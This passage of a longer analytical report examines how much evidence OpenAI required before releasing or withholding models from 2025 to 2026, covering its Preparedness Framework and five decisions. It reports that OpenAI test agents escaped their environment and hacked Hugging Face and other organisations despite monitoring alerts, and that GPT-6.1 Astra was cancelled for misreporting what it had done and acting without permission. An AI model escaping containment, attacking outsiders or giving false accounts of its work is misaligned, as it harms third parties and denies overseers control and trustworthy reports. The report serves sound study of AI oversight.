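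A developer can also find a serious problem before release and withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company had not distinguished between these in 2025 when it wrote that deployment aids safety.

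## What evidence has OpenAI required in its own release decisions since?

Since March 2025 OpenAI has several times taken precautions on weak evidence of danger, so Brundage's description doesn't fit its conduct as a whole. It fits best in 2026, when employees asked for closer monitoring of the company's tests and executives told them the tests had to stay on schedule. OpenAI was most willing to act on only a possibility of danger when it could add safeguards to a model and still release it.

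Five decisions are documented well enough to compare. Two are from 2025 and concern ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. The other three are from 2026. OpenAI let security tests continue, and its agents later attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then delayed the model GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

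| Decision | What was known | What was uncertain | What OpenAI did | Who had to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It could act online and reach users' files | Whether it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Released it with extra safeguards | Anyone who wanted fewer safeguards |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Nobody can recall published weights | How dangerous an attacker could make the models | Delayed them, tested a worst case, released them | Those who wanted to release |
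| Security tests, May to July 2026 | Agents had gone online without permission | Whether they would harm outsiders | Let the tests continue | Those who wanted to stop |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Agents had attacked real organisations | Whether the company's safety practices were adequate | Delayed the release and paused some training | Those who wanted to proceed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It did worse than its predecessor on two safety measures | How much harm these faults would do | Cancelled the release | Those who wanted to release |

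These cases can't show how often OpenAI acts on thin evidence, because they aren't a random sample. OpenAI publicized the care it took over the first two, and the others became public largely because something had gone wrong. If an employee asked for two more weeks before a routine launch, the public would normally never hear about it, whether or not the request was granted. The episodes from the previous section also give mixed evidence. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but paused its long-horizon model in 2026 after seeing it misbehave.

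There is also no evidence that the 2025 statement influenced any of these decisions. The Preparedness Framework links to the statement, but only to its passages on community effort and methods that scale. Some complaints about OpenAI are older than the statement. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

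### The standard of evidence in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about six weeks after the statement. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement.

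A model has "High" capability if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, for example, that means meaningfully helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model has "Critical" capability if it would open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The evidence OpenAI needs depends on the decision it is making.

| Decision | Evidence OpenAI needs | What happens without it |
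|---|---|---|
| Whether to test a model under the policy | A "plausible chance" that it reaches a threshold | The policy doesn't apply |
| Whether to treat it as High | Test scores above a preset level, or a judgement on all the evidence | Reviewers may recommend no further action, or ask for deeper study |
| Whether to release a High model | Reviewers' confidence in the safeguards | More tests, more safeguards or a restricted release |
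| Whether to lower safeguards after a rival's release | Rigorous confirmation of what the rival did | The safeguards stay |

The burden of proof shifts when OpenAI classifies a model as High. Before then, somebody has to find evidence of a dangerous ability. Afterward, the rule is close to the reverse of "just keep shipping", because the company may not release the model until its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, is satisfied that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

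A model that scores just under the preset level is a harder case. OpenAI wrote that it regards any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If the preset level is 60% and a model scores 55%, its real ability may well be above 60%. The group can order a deeper study for that reason, but it can also accept the score and recommend nothing further. OpenAI did promise to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

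The policy also directly answers the charge that OpenAI would act only on imminent dangers. In a footnote, OpenAI recognised that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI couldn't learn of such harms from past deployments, so it was committing to act partly on theory.

The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI did not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the policy, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two reviewers could agree on every fact in a report on a model's safeguards and still disagree about whether to release the model.

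The final decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can accept any remaining risk and decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) sorted the policy's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or discourage an action, and their title states their conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That is a fair reading of what the text guarantees, but how the leadership uses its discretion has to be judged from the later cases.

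### Rivals' releases and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the wording puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax the safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

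Two of those conditions could be easy to meet. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. And once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, relaxing the safeguards adds little to the overall risk, so almost any change would meet that condition. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the level of safeguards for all of them. OpenAI was aware of this danger and said it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety."

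The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the policy's criteria, which include severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. It planned to handle the problem in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

This change matters to the GPT-2 dispute because propaganda and fake news were among the main things OpenAI feared in 2019. Under the 2025 policy, even the strongest evidence that a model could write convincing propaganda would not by itself get the model rated High. Someone with the worries of February 2019 would have to raise them under another policy, and would have no preset threshold to cite.

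OpenAI had an argument for the change. A flood of fake articles does its damage gradually and would rarely kill thousands of people, and a policy that tracks every harm may give too little attention to the worst ones. Persuasive ability can also do good. Fortune mentioned research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI still covers persuasion in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk and includes election interference under that heading.

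### ChatGPT agent and the lack of "definitive evidence"

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. It could browse the web, run commands in a terminal and connect to a user's files. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that a novice could use the model to cause severe biological harm, and called its decision to treat the model as High "a precautionary approach".

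Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the press the same explanation, according to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and flagging suspicious requests for experts to review. Her colleague Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures, though he couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous.

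This case counts against Brundage's charge more clearly than any other. OpenAI acted on a danger it couldn't rule out, though it had no overwhelming evidence and no sign of an imminent attack. Its policy didn't strictly require this, since its reviewers could have asked for more study before classifying the model. In August, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, one of the GPT-5 models, the same way and gave almost the same justification.

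The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision in *Risky Business* and called this kind of precaution "essential". *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objected that OpenAI hadn't said whether it met the policy's High standard for security, and that outsiders couldn't have checked such a claim anyway.

OpenAI still released the model, so we can learn little from the case about what would make the company wait. The safeguards cost it some money and annoyed some biologists who had legitimate questions, but they did not change the launch date. A company might accept weak evidence for such a precaution but demand much more before giving up a launch.

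### The gpt-oss models and the return to open weights

The gpt-oss models were the first language models since GPT-2 whose weights OpenAI published. Safeguards like those on ChatGPT agent would have been of little use once people could download the models, so the question was whether the models would be dangerous without any safeguards.

OpenAI had planned to publish its open-weight models in mid-July 2025. On 11 July Altman announced on X that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because the release would be irreversible. Brundage had made the same argument about GPT-2 in 2020. OpenAI published the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

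Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests should match what an attacker could do with a model, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released." OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks in both areas with the company's own tools, which few attackers could match. OpenAI reported that this version fell short of the framework's High capability level in both areas and did worse than o3, an earlier closed model that was also below High. Compared with other developers' open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

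The people who wanted to publish therefore had to produce the evidence before the release. In that respect OpenAI was more careful than it had been in 2019 with GPT-2, when it announced its fears without an experiment to support them. In 2025 it privately did what an attacker would do before publishing both models on the same day. A test like this is quicker than a staged release and exposes nobody to the model while it runs, but it can only find dangers that the testers think to look for.

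OpenAI was also looking for different dangers. The worst-case training concerned weapons and hacking, while the 2019 concerns about spam, impersonation and fake news were no longer reasons to withhold a model. By then anyone could get fluent text from dozens of other models, so withholding one more would have prevented very little of this misuse.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked by unknown AI models, which turned out to be OpenAI's. During tests of their hacking ability, the company's agents had got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete the tests, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI staff did not realise that the models had broken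 out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. Meta and Anthropic later reported that their own models had hacked outside companies during tests.

OpenAI had some warning of the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to, and that OpenAI let the evaluation run. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In its August report on the incident, which Sabin quoted, OpenAI accepted that with hindsight "some early signals" could have "triggered an earlier response".

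These signals were serious by the standard OpenAI set in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework lists "trying to escape a container" (the closed environment in which a model runs) as an example of evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. OpenAI also warned that a model able to get past such barriers "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

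The on-call decision looks worse now than it may have looked in June. Suppose stopping a test loses 1 unit of work and, if the alert is genuine, prevents an expected 45 units of harm. Staff should stop the test whenever the chance of a genuine alert is above about 2%. If 99 alerts in 100 are false, they would be right to carry on. But the agents had already gone online without permission a month earlier. If staff knew about that, they should have put the chance of a genuine alert well above what the usual rate of false alarms would suggest.

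OpenAI had a respectable reason to be reluctant to stop the tests, since it was running them to find out how dangerous its models were and stopping would have delayed that knowledge. On 29 September, the New York Times reported another reason, which is harder to defend. According to its article, published in India by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company added no security measures.

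This is the closest example on record of the attitude Brundage feared. The employees asked for closer monitoring, not for OpenAI to cancel a model. The monitoring would itself have produced evidence, but the release date took priority. The newspaper had seen the messages, so the exchange doesn't rest on memory alone, though the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees. The e-mails don't show what proof would have changed the executives' minds, and the executives may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough.

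OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report and concern seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He also said OpenAI recognised the need to move faster on safety, had slowed some of its AI development, and was changing how it protected its research and tests. His remarks, which don't contradict the e-mails, appear in a longer Chinese account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

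According to the same account, outside researchers met resistance even with a working demonstration. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI at first objected to the firm's methods, and its head of information security described the lengths the researchers had gone to as pathetic. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Bug reports aren't release decisions, but the episode suggests that the resistance was partly about who brought the evidence, since the evidence itself was about as strong as it could be.

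In October, three former employees published a letter about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The headline described the dismissed staff as involved in the investigation of the attack. The dispute raised a related worry, because if employees came to think that investigating such incidents was risky for them, the company would hear less bad news. However, the firings are poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who raise concerns, because the two sides disagree about them.

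### The delayed and cancelled models

OpenAI became much more cautious after the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra while it reviewed its safety practices, then released the model in September.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this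 might be unsafe.

In this case, OpenAI gave up a finished product because of faults it had measured in its own tests. It acted before the model harmed a customer, and none of the faults Jain described amounted to an imminent catastrophe. The burden of proof fell on the model's supporters, who couldn't show that it was reliable.

The cancellation is weaker evidence about how OpenAI handles doubt, because the test results weren't especially doubtful. The model had done worse than its predecessor, and that comparison gave the company a clear reason to stop. A model that scored exactly as well as GPT-6 Astra while being able to do more damage would have been a harder decision. (OpenAI used a comparison of this kind in November 2019 to opposite effect, when it released the full GPT-2 partly because the text was barely more convincing than the previous model's.)

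Waiting would also have done OpenAI fairly little harm by then, because customers already had plenty of new models to use. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. The company was also under heavy pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack in August, and days before the cancellation OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. Another model that ignored its limits would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under other circumstances too, but nobody outside the company can know.

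Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, also acknowledged the slowdown in an interview about Astra's release schedule. 华尔街见闻 summarized the interview in Chinese under the headline *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路* ("OpenAI admits: for AGI safety, it delayed its latest model, and even making money has to give way"). Employees had told the Times that Brockman made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, so he was describing a change in a policy that was partly his own.

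In the same interview, Brockman said he expected AGI to arrive gradually rather than at a sudden moment. He thought people might look back in two years and find that it had already quietly arrived. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI had connected holding back a model with the belief that AGI would come as a jump. In 2026 Brockman, one of its leaders, rejected that belief but was still holding back a model.
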